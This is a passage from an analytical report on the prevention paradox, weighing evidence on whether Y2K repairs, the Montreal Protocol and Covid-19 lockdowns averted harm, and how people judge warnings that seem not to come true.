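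Testing also made the most frightening part of the warning less credible. Many people feared that chips embedded in lifts, pumps and other equipment would fail, and nobody could reprogram them. Thomas cites research from 1997 in which around 5 per cent of embedded systems failed compliance tests. The Senate committee heard projections of 2 to 3 per cent in late 1998 and early 1999, but by the last quarter of 1999 the predicted rate was 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower. These figures may not all measure the same thing, since a device can fail a compliance test by displaying the wrong date and otherwise work perfectly. Quiggin thinks the low rate was foreseeable, because a chip that depended on knowing the date would have failed whenever someone changed its battery.

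Some systems did fail because of the date change, or appeared to. A ground station for American spy satellites broke down, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Surveys found computer failures at about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain. The Senate committee collected hundreds of reports of failures but could not verify them all or confirm that Y2K was the cause. It found no serious disruption anywhere.

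It also found that governments had underreported incidents. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Australia and Germany, told the Cooperation Center they had had none, although reliable news services had described many. Neither companies nor governments had a reason to advertise faults they could quietly fix. The lack of official reports from unprepared countries is therefore poor evidence that they had no small failures, but much better evidence that they had no large ones, because a government cannot easily hide a national blackout or the collapse of its banks.

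### Italy, Russia and South Korea

The Senate committee reported that most analysts agreed the United States had spent more per head on Y2K than Italy or Russia. In Italy, automated systems failed at the courthouses of Naples and Venice, and a court computer in Bari erased its data for 1999. In Russia, a boiler pump failed and left 8,900 people without heat, and telephone switches broke down in two areas. These failures caused real trouble, but fell far short of the breakdown that the travel warnings implied.

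South Korea is a weaker comparison because neither the committee nor Quiggin says how much the country spent or prepared. The committee lists court summonses dated 1900, faulty hospital equipment and a loss of heating in an apartment building. It also lists the country twice, as "Republic of Korea" and as "South Korea", and some of the same incidents seem to appear under both names, so the number of entries is a poor measure of which country fared worse.

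Defenders of the spending have offered three explanations for the low spenders' good fortune, and Quiggin has a fourth.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Low spenders depended less on computers. | Little trouble in poor countries, but serious trouble in a computerised country that did little, such as Italy. | No serious trouble in either. |
| They started late and used software that others had repaired. | Updated products work, and the same products fail where nobody installed the update. | Several reported failures fit this pattern. |
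| They spent more than observers reported. | Records of extra work, especially in late 1999. | The Senate committee thinks late work was underestimated, but gives no spending figures. |
| The danger was small outside a few critical systems. | Little trouble among all unprepared groups, including small firms in rich countries. | This fits for serious failures. Minor ones are hard to count. |

Lower dependence on computers may explain why very poor countries escaped harm. Quiggin calls this explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread, though less so than in the United States. He adds that the oldest programs were the most exposed, so less advanced computer users should have suffered more. Lower dependence better explains the gap in spending. A country with half as many computers per head could spend half as much per head and protect each machine just as well. Nobody could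 check this in 2000, because little was known about how far other countries had automated their power and telephone networks.

Direct evidence supports the late-starter explanation. American merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to the payment software CyberCash charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings where nobody had installed the manufacturer's update. These products failed without the updates, so an Italian firm that installed the repaired versions would have had much of the protection Americans had paid for, while seeming to have spent almost nothing.

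Quiggin replies that shared repairs should not have helped much if, as campaigners had said, somebody needed to check vast numbers of individual devices. He adds that if Italy could wait for other people's repairs, Australia could have done so too. This second point is a good criticism of the A$12 billion that Australia reportedly spent, but a weaker one of American spending, because some country had to develop the tools and repairs that the others borrowed.

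Countries that spent little probably did more than observers noticed. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to follow. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and by the next one, in June 1999, nearly all of the more than 170 countries attending had started a serious national effort. But much of the late work was cheap. Many organisations set their computers' clocks back to a year the programs could handle. Others put extra staff on duty and ran things by hand for the night. If measures like these were enough, the low spenders were not idle, as the defenders say, but they also did not need to spend much, as Quiggin argues.

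Unprepared small firms in the United States are a useful check on these explanations because they shared a country, and often suppliers, with the big spenders. Low national dependence on computers cannot explain why these firms avoided serious trouble. Repaired commercial software can explain part of it, as can the triviality of most of their faults, in Quiggin's view. The existing data cannot separate these two causes, and both probably contributed.

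### Was the danger real, and was the money well spent?

The danger was real for large systems that relied on correct dates. Tests at Chrysler and Kraft found faults that would have stopped work, and unrepaired products in several countries failed when predicted. Replying to programmers under his blog post, Quiggin agreed that Y2K was a big deal for big organisations with critical systems of this kind, and that the repair effort succeeded. The warnings that embedded chips would bring down society were closer to a false alarm. Whether Y2K was averted harm or a false alarm therefore depends on which of its many warnings is meant, though people argue about it as if there were only one.

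The last part of the spending was probably not worthwhile. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body with no date-critical systems, where the recommended response included checking the microwave ovens. Even Thomas, on the other side of the debate, says that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock, so that customers would have to replace it.

Kraft's results suggest how to decide which systems were worth testing. Kraft ran about 250 tests for each fault it found, so at a hypothetical $500 per test, finding each fault would have cost about $125,000. Spending that much is reasonable if the fault could let dangerous food reach the shelves, but not if it would only put the wrong date on a bus ticket.

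The Senate committee judged the whole effort justified, based on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999. This is a fair defence of decisions made at that time, but a weaker defence of money that organisations committed late in 1999, after months without serious failures and a sharp drop in estimates of the embedded-chip problem. Managers still could not have waited for that later evidence before starting on critical systems, because if it had pointed to serious problems, they would have had no time left for repairs.

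Some of the excess spending had other benefits. Organisations replaced ageing equipment and wrote down for the first time how their systems worked, and the US Defense Department found out how many critical systems it had. Nobody seems to have compared these gains with the costs. Australia's only official account of its programme was a 17-page report with no cost-benefit analysis. Quiggin goes further and claims that most of the money was wasted, but he has no breakdown of spending between critical systems and everything else, which weakens his claim.

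Many people soon concluded that Y2K had been mostly hype. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers in which 63 per cent held this view.

### Y2K in the AI debate of 2026

That verdict has made Y2K a convenient comparison for people who doubt warnings about AI. *Fear Is Not an Argument* (Lemire, 2026) calls the claim that systems like ChatGPT might soon kill us "vague and unfalsifiable", then turns to the Year-2000 bug. *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026) opens by suggesting that someone planned the current panic, but concedes that there is no direct proof. *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (Willies, 2026) accepts that the bug was real but complains that fear of it set off a spending frenzy, and that corporations are now repeating it with AI. *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) makes the same comparison in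 its title and calls for the nation to modernise "but safely".

Willies's version is better because it roughly matches what happened, which was overspending on a real danger. A critic who treats Y2K as a panic about nothing has to explain away the repairs. Pitcher (2026) runs into this problem in *AI alarmism is all too human*, which includes the bug in a history of alarms about technology that "proved groundless". Pitcher, who worked on the bug in Britain's Cabinet Office, then writes that no aircraft crashed "because we were on top of it", which would mean the alarm had good grounds.

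Supporters of AI warnings can misuse the case too. In the week after OpenAI dismissed and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, the columnist Peggy Noonan urged people to concentrate "as if this is Y2K, only real". She was arguing for more alarm about AI, but she assumed, as the sceptics do, that the Y2K threat was not real.

Loeb regards Y2K as a challenge that people met successfully, but he is more interested in how it arose. American data standards from 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years because they saved money, and the computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about them in 1971, to little effect. By the 1990s computers ran power, banking and telephone networks, so the shortcut affected even people who had never used a computer. Loeb thinks that AI is entering the same networks for the same reasons, cost and efficiency, and that talk of human extinction may distract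 from this. His essay is a good argument for watching how institutions adopt AI, but it leaves open whether the more extreme warnings are right.

Y2K was an unusually easy danger to check. Engineers knew the cause and the date, they could set a clock forward to see what would break, and they could repair the bug completely, though doing so was expensive. Nobody was trying to make the bug worse, whereas criminals look for weaknesses in AI systems. A critic who cites Y2K to dismiss an AI warning needs an equivalent of Italy: a place where people used equally capable models with few safeguards and came to no harm.

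AI developers already fix on failure when they patch a chatbot after users find a flaw. This policy is sensible for faults they can repair afterwards. Quiggin made an exception for systems whose failure would be intolerable, and the people who give the most serious warnings about AI believe that future models belong in that category.

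## Ozone, Covid-19 and models of the world without safeguards

Neither ozone depletion nor Covid-19 has a good comparison country that went without safeguards. Winds carry ozone-depleting gases around the globe, so a country that kept using them would still have benefited from other countries' restraint, and eventually every country joined the treaty against them. Covid-19 reached almost every country within months, and nearly all governments responded. Researchers therefore have to calculate what the safeguards prevented. Scientists broadly accept the result for ozone but still dispute the best-known one for Covid-19.

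### How the chemicals destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are stable and harmless to breathe. Their stability also lets them drift up to the ozone layer intact. There, as the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

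Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland's theory predicted a gradual worldwide loss of ozone, and official American estimates of its eventual size fell from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported that about a third of the springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had disappeared. The models had missed the effect of clouds. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, or NOAA (2026), a ring of wind around Antarctica, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the ozone layer, and chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles in ways that speed up ozone destruction. The warning was right about the cause but greatly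 underestimated the damage over Antarctica, where it first became obvious.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, originally required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would have left chlorine levels rising. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996 and later in poorer ones. By November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

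### Simulating the world avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals. They used a computer model of the atmosphere in which chemistry, sunlight, temperature and wind all affect one another. Given the real history of emissions, the model produced roughly the ozone levels that instruments had recorded. For the "world avoided" run, they instead assumed that production of the chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year, about half the growth rate of the early 1970s. The model then calculated how much chlorine and bromine would reach the ozone layer, how much ozone they would destroy, how the loss would change temperatures and winds, and how much ultraviolet light would reach the ground.

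| Simulated year | What happens without regulation |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 per cent of the world's ozone has gone, compared with 1980. |
| About 2040 | The world average falls to a level that scientists now count as an ozone hole. |
| 2053 to 2058 | Ozone in the lower part of the layer over the tropics collapses to near zero. |
| 2060 | Sunburning radiation in the northern mid-latitude summer has more than doubled. |
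| 2065 | 67 per cent of the world's ozone has gone. |

The tropical ozone collapse is sudden because the reactions that destroy ozone require cold air. Stronger rising air cools the lower ozone layer over the tropics until these reactions, which now occur over Antarctica, can start. By 2065, the summer sun in a city such as Washington would burn skin in about five minutes.

Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh repeated the exercise in 2012 with a different model and also found a worldwide collapse by the middle of the century. This makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of Newman's software.

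The simulation's weakest assumption is the growth rate, which depends on people's choices rather than chemistry. At 3 per cent a year, production in 2065 would be about 14 times its 1975 level, but at 1 per cent it would be about 2.4 times. Some restraint was likely even without a treaty. American shoppers had begun to give up spray cans before the federal ban on CFC aerosols in 1978, and world production fell for several years before rising again in the 1980s. Slower growth would have delayed the worst ozone losses, perhaps by decades, but it would not have prevented serious damage, because some CFCs last about a century in the atmosphere and even constant production would have kept increasing the amount there for a long time.

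Estimates for past years need less guesswork about growth. Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, combined the chlorine levels expected without regulation with the weather that actually occurred. They found that without the protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013, and a deep hole would also have opened over the North Pole in the cold Arctic winter of 2011.

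Estimates of the treaty's effect on health depend on assumptions about human behaviour. In *Skin cancer risks avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, van Dijk and colleagues (2013) estimated that by 2030 the treaty would prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year. They assumed that people would have spent as much time in the sun as before. Without the treaty, skin would have burned much faster and many people would have covered up or stayed indoors, so the number of cancers avoided is less certain than the amount of ozone saved.

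### Measuring the recovery

Nobody can observe the world avoided, but scientists can check another prediction from the same chemistry, that ozone will return as chlorine declines. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared.

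An increase in ozone would not by itself show that the treaty caused it. Weather changes the ozone hole from year to year, and greenhouse gases cool the upper atmosphere, which slows some of the reactions that destroy ozone. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes. A decline in ozone-depleting substances should affect ozone more at some heights and in some months than in others, and greenhouse gases should produce a different pattern. The team used models to work out both patterns, which they call fingerprints, estimated how much the climate varies naturally, and compared the results with observations. *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, by the lead author, Wang, reports with 95 per cent confidence that the decline in ozone-depleting substances drove most of the observed pattern, and that natural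 variability alone is unlikely to explain it. MIT News describes the study as the first to show this with high statistical confidence.

In the water plant formula, Newman's simulation is evidence about p, the chance of harm without safeguards, and the fingerprint is evidence about e, the share of the danger that the safeguards removed. It would be odd to accept that removing chlorine restores ozone but deny that adding much more would have destroyed it, though a sceptic who accepts only the fingerprint could still think the 2065 forecast too pessimistic.

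The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence for or against recovery. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a maximum shortfall of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and the Ozone Secretariat adds that ozone levels inside the hole stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s. The vortex explanation is reasonable because scientists measure the vortex separately from the ozone. But anyone who offers it should also avoid the mistake in the title of WMO's 2025 article, which treats one small hole as confirmation of recovery.

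Newman also estimated that the hole in 2026 would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. Its average area was 9.6 million square miles, so the decline in these chemicals made it very roughly a tenth to a sixth smaller than it would have been.

The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Space debris and leaks of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists an executive summary of the next assessment, with the full report due by the end of the year.

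*Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites ozone as a real danger that a treaty averted. The example is fair, but the page's statement that "the ozone layer recovered" is several decades early.

Continued measurement has also exposed cheating. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a second team later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) credits continuous monitoring with a key role in evaluating the treaty. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. At their meeting in November 2026, the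 treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but did not agree on a decision. If the measurements stop, it will be much harder to answer people who say there was never a problem.

### The people who said there was no danger

In the early 1990s, critics disputed the cause of ozone depletion. Dixy Lee Ray, a former chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs did. Volcanoes do emit a lot of chlorine, but mostly as hydrogen chloride, which dissolves in water, so rain washes most of it out before it reaches the ozone layer. Satellites also found hydrogen fluoride in the ozone layer, in amounts that matched the breakdown of CFCs and that no natural source could explain.

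The physicist Fred Singer told a US congressional hearing in September 1995 that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion, while some members of Congress were trying to cancel or delay the American ban. Three weeks later Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen for their work on ozone.

The critics had a better argument about ultraviolet light. Scotto and colleagues had reported in *Science* in 1988 that the amount reaching eight American monitoring stations had fallen slightly since 1974, although the theory implied that it should have risen. Ozone loss over the United States was still small, and local air pollution may have hidden its effect. McKenzie and colleagues found clearer evidence in New Zealand, where the air is cleaner and peak summer levels of sunburning radiation rose by about 12 per cent during the 1990s. Until then, people outside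 the far south had good reason to say that the harm to their health had been predicted but not observed. Some of the scarier stories were false alarms. Researchers examined sheep in southern Chile that the ozone hole had supposedly blinded and found that they had an eye infection.

In July 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh reminded his Twitter followers that they had once heard constant warnings about the ozone layer and then heard nothing more, and suggested that the threat had never been serious. His argument is a nearly perfect example of the prevention paradox. Other users replied that people stopped talking about the problem because governments had banned the chemicals that caused it.

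That reply is correct. The evidence comes from measurements that continued after most people had stopped paying attention. The ozone hole also still forms every spring. Unlike the water plant's managers, the treaty's defenders can point to a harm that had already begun before their safeguard stopped it from growing.

### How many deaths did Europe avert?

In June 2020 a team at Imperial College London published the best-known estimate of how many deaths Europe's measures against Covid-19 prevented, in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020). The team studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020, by which time about 130,000 people there had died of Covid-19. They estimated that about 3.1 million more would have died without government measures, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million.

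They could not start from confirmed cases, because countries were testing too few people, so they started from deaths:

1. Using estimates of how many infected people die and how long they take to die, they worked back from each day's deaths to the infections a few weeks earlier.
2. From the infections, they estimated the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when this falls below 1.
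3. They assumed that the reproduction number changed only on days when a government introduced one of five measures: closing schools, banning public events, telling sick people to isolate, encouraging social distancing, and lockdown.
4. They kept the number at its starting value, let the simulated epidemic run until early May, and subtracted the deaths in the real world from those in the simulated one.

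By one estimate, lockdown alone cut transmission by 81 per cent. In the same model's simulation of a world without measures, the virus infects most of the population within a few months and slows only when few people are left to infect.

The main objection concerns the third step. People had started to stay at home before anyone ordered them to, because they could see what was happening in northern Italy, but Flaxman's model could represent this change only as the effect of a government measure. *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used phone data to compare neighbouring areas of the United States with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60 per cent, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. The study measured shopping in America rather than infection in Europe, but it shows how much people can change their behaviour without orders.

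Small differences in behaviour can greatly change the course of an epidemic. In an invented example, each infected person infects four others, so one case leads to 4,096 new cases in the sixth round of infection, after about six weeks. If frightened people halve their contacts without being ordered to, each case infects two others, and the sixth round has only 64 new cases. The ozone simulation is much less sensitive to its assumed growth rate. Cutting that rate from 3 per cent to 1 per cent reduces production about sixfold after ninety years.

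A second objection is that the method tends to attribute the whole decline to the last measure. Most governments introduced all their measures within two or three weeks, usually ending with lockdown, and deaths follow infections by about three weeks, though the delay varies a lot. If transmission fell gradually while the measures were being introduced, a model that allows only sudden drops can still fit the deaths well by placing one large drop near the end of that period.

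Sweden is a good test of this because its epidemic slowed without a lockdown. The model accounted for Sweden by allowing the last measure in each country to have an extra effect. In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020), Soltesz and colleagues pointed out that the model therefore credited Sweden's ban on public events with nearly as large an effect as lockdowns elsewhere, although the same ban appeared to do little in other countries. They concluded that the data were not sufficient to separate the effects of individual measures.

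*Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent* (Chin and colleagues, 2021) compared the model with another from Imperial College that tracked people's movements instead of government orders. The second model fitted the European data better and showed little or no benefit from lockdown, because transmission had usually fallen a long way before lockdown began. The statistician Simon Wood estimated past infections from British deaths, without assuming sudden drops, and also found that infections were probably falling before the first national lockdown.

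In a published reply to Soltesz, Flaxman and colleagues stood by their finding that lockdown had a large effect. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that the effects of measures introduced so close together were hard to tell apart. They had also described the world without measures as illustrative, since people would have changed their behaviour anyway, so the estimate of averted deaths was likely to be too high. Many news reports left this out and said that lockdowns had saved three million lives.

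The 3.1 million figure is a reasonable estimate of how many more people would have died if everyone had carried on as normal, though it may be too low because the model left out the extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. Most of the public argument was about how many more would have died if governments had issued no orders. The figure is too high for that, and nobody knows by how much.

The model implies that nearly 29,000 people in Sweden would have died by 4 May if nothing had changed, but fewer than 3,000 did. Voluntary caution and fairly light rules apparently averted most of the simulated deaths, at least for those two months. But by the summer Sweden's death rate was about five times Denmark's and more than ten times Norway's, both of which had acted earlier and more strictly. Stricter measures therefore probably saved lives too, though far fewer than a comparison with people behaving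 normally would suggest.

Later reviews have not settled how well the restrictions worked. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2022), in *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality*, estimated that the first lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by an average of 0.2 per cent, but other researchers objected to their choice of studies. The Royal Society (2023) reviewed a much wider set of evidence and concluded that packages of strict measures had reduced transmission.

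### Why people trust one estimate more than the other

Politics is part of the explanation. Lockdown confined people to their homes, while the ban on CFCs mostly changed the gas in their refrigerators, so many more people had a reason to question the Covid-19 estimate. But the two estimates also differ in ways that should matter to someone with no stake in either.

| | Ozone | Covid-19 in Europe |
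|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the cause | Chemists measured the key reactions in laboratories. | The virus spreads through contact, but nobody had measured how far each order would reduce contact. |
| Predictions made beforehand | Molina and Rowland predicted ozone loss in 1974, before anyone had observed it. | Forecasts of an uncontrolled epidemic assumed normal behaviour, which ended almost at once. |
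| Dependence on human choices | Mainly the growth rate of production. | Nearly all of the result. |
| Later measurements | Ozone fell as chlorine rose and began to return as it declined. | Deaths fell, but orders and voluntary caution had arrived together. |
| Agreement between models | Independent models found the same collapse. | Models from the same university disagreed about lockdown. |

Human choices probably matter most, because they also explain the disagreement between the Covid-19 models. Even if Flaxman's team had known more about the virus, they would not have known what frightened Italians would have done without an order. The ozone scientists had an advantage, because chlorine atoms react the same way whether or not people know about the danger.

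These differences suggest a test for any claim that a safeguard averted harm. The people making the claim should first say whether their imagined world lacks only the official safeguard or everything people did in response to the danger. Their model should reproduce what happened with the safeguard in place, and at least part of the model should rest on evidence collected independently of that outcome. They should then vary their assumptions about human behaviour and report how much the estimate changes. If it changes a lot, they should report a wide range. Finally, they should name a measurement that could still prove them wrong, and someone has to keep taking it. Predictions published beforehand make the claim much stronger, and a later section explains how to score them.

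A claim about the water plant would pass only part of this test. Engineers can give the model the disguised request with the filter on and off, and check whether the code it writes would shut down a copy of the plant's pumps. Anyone with the same model can repeat this check, as with ozone chemistry. Whether a gang would have asked for the code, used it and got past the night operator depends on how people behave, as in the Covid-19 estimates. A company that multiplies the number of requests it blocked by the damage each might have done, and announces the total as harm averted, takes Flaxman's third step without his caveat.

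## How voters, officials and the public judge a disaster that did not happen

A careful estimate of averted harm does little for an adviser if the audience considers only that no disaster happened. The prevention paradox rests on the assumption that audiences judge this way and then turn against whoever gave the warning. Psychologists, weather researchers and political scientists have each tested parts of that assumption, but hardly anyone has tested all of it at once. The results are more mixed than the idea's popularity suggests.

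### Judging a decision by its result

People judge decisions by how they turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor performs a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to the patient's life expectancy, but kills 8 per cent of patients. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points.

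The original experiment had only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023) repeated it online with 692 people and found a larger effect. Ratings after good and bad results differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

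A year without an attack on a water plant is a good result, so outcome bias alone should make an observer think better of the company that fixed its model. The prevention paradox appears only if the observer takes the absence of an attack for granted and treats the six weeks of lost sales as the result. Baron and Hershey also asked students to judge gambles for money, and the students thought better of a choice when they learned that the rejected option would have turned out badly. People apparently credit a decision for avoiding a bad outcome if they can see what that outcome would have been. They can't see what most safeguards prevented, and a later section describes attempts to show them.

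Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outsider who does not know what the decision-maker knew can learn something about it from the outcome, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. A minister who cannot follow a technical argument about pump controls is such an outsider. Judging by the result is a mistake only when the minister already has the adviser's evidence and probabilities.

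### Near misses: "it held" and "it almost failed"

Outcome bias also leads people to think well of someone who took a risk and was lucky. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the one who failed lower. In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose riskier options than those who did not. Those who knew felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

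*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested how people respond to near misses, using scenarios about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) took fewer precautions afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) took more.

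The near miss at the water plant, where a night operator noticed an intruder and cut the link, could be described as a success or as luck. One manager could report that the plant's last line of defence worked, and another that the operator had been about to go on a break. The right description depends on how reliable the operator was. If trained staff would catch such an intruder 99 times in 100, it is fair to say the defence worked. If this operator just happened to glance at the right screen, the plant was lucky and needs a better defence.

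AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace health specialists, says that near misses reassure people much more often than they alarm them, and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings. Most people have never had a serious accident, so they conclude from experience that precautions are unnecessary. The article compares them to someone who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away in a place with no elephants.

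### Warnings followed by nothing

American tornado warnings provide the most data on the cry-wolf effect, because about three-quarters of them are what forecasters call false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the warned area during the warning. Unlike most warnings in this report, they can't help prevent the disaster, although they can save people from it. So when residents see nothing happen, they are not overlooking a tornado that somebody prevented.

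The strongest evidence for the effect comes from tornado deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates, controlling for other differences. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more where the rate was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe how people responded to warnings, so it is an inference that the additional casualties resulted from people ignoring them.

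In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what people had done. They found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action, with the odds about 18 per cent lower for every ten additional false alarms per hundred warnings.

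But the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. Their impressions also did not predict whether they acted. Residents seem unlikely to have lost faith in forecasters over mistakes they had not noticed. Some other difference between the 17 places might explain the result, and the researchers urge caution.

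Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. However, the average false-alarm rate in these counties was about 87 per cent, and roughly 30 per cent of participants lived where every recent warning had been false. Few counties had mostly accurate warnings, so the survey would have had trouble detecting an effect.

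Studies of hurricanes have also found little sign that false alarms discourage people from evacuating. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two storms in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina instead, and Dow and Cutter found no evidence that this made people less willing to evacuate when Hurricane Fran approached later that summer.

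A laboratory experiment can vary the false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students manage road maintenance over 60 simulated winter nights, 18 of them freezing. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20 per cent. A computer gave the students advice, which was more cautious for some groups than for others.

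| Computer advised salting when the chance of a freeze was at least | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 |

Students trusted the advice more when it produced fewer false alarms, but average trust rose only from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale. The most and least cautious advice both led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers calling this the first controlled evidence they knew of for "a significant cry wolf effect" in weather decisions, though a moderate one.

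The table also shows why forecasters take a risk when they warn less often to protect their reputation. The computer with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Telling students the probability of a freeze worked better. Those who saw it followed the advice more often, and their decisions cost about $50 less per night on average.

Differences between these studies help explain their conflicting results. The students received dozens of alarms in one sitting and paid for each unnecessary response, while a family that spends half an hour in the basement loses very little. Residents may also disagree with forecasters about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground, and 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have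 given. A tornado that hits the next town counts as a false alarm in the statistics, but residents may see it as a disaster they narrowly escaped and take the next warning more seriously. On this evidence, false alarms probably damage trust somewhat when they are frequent, burdensome and seemingly careless, but a few of them do not reliably destroy it.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that prevention goes unrewarded comes from American elections. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties with votes for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect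 on votes.

They also estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, with a statistical range of roughly $3 to $27. The next project might do less good than past ones, since governments tend to start with the most urgent. Even at the bottom of the range, preparedness appears to save more than it costs. The federal government nevertheless spent an average of $195 million a year on it, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

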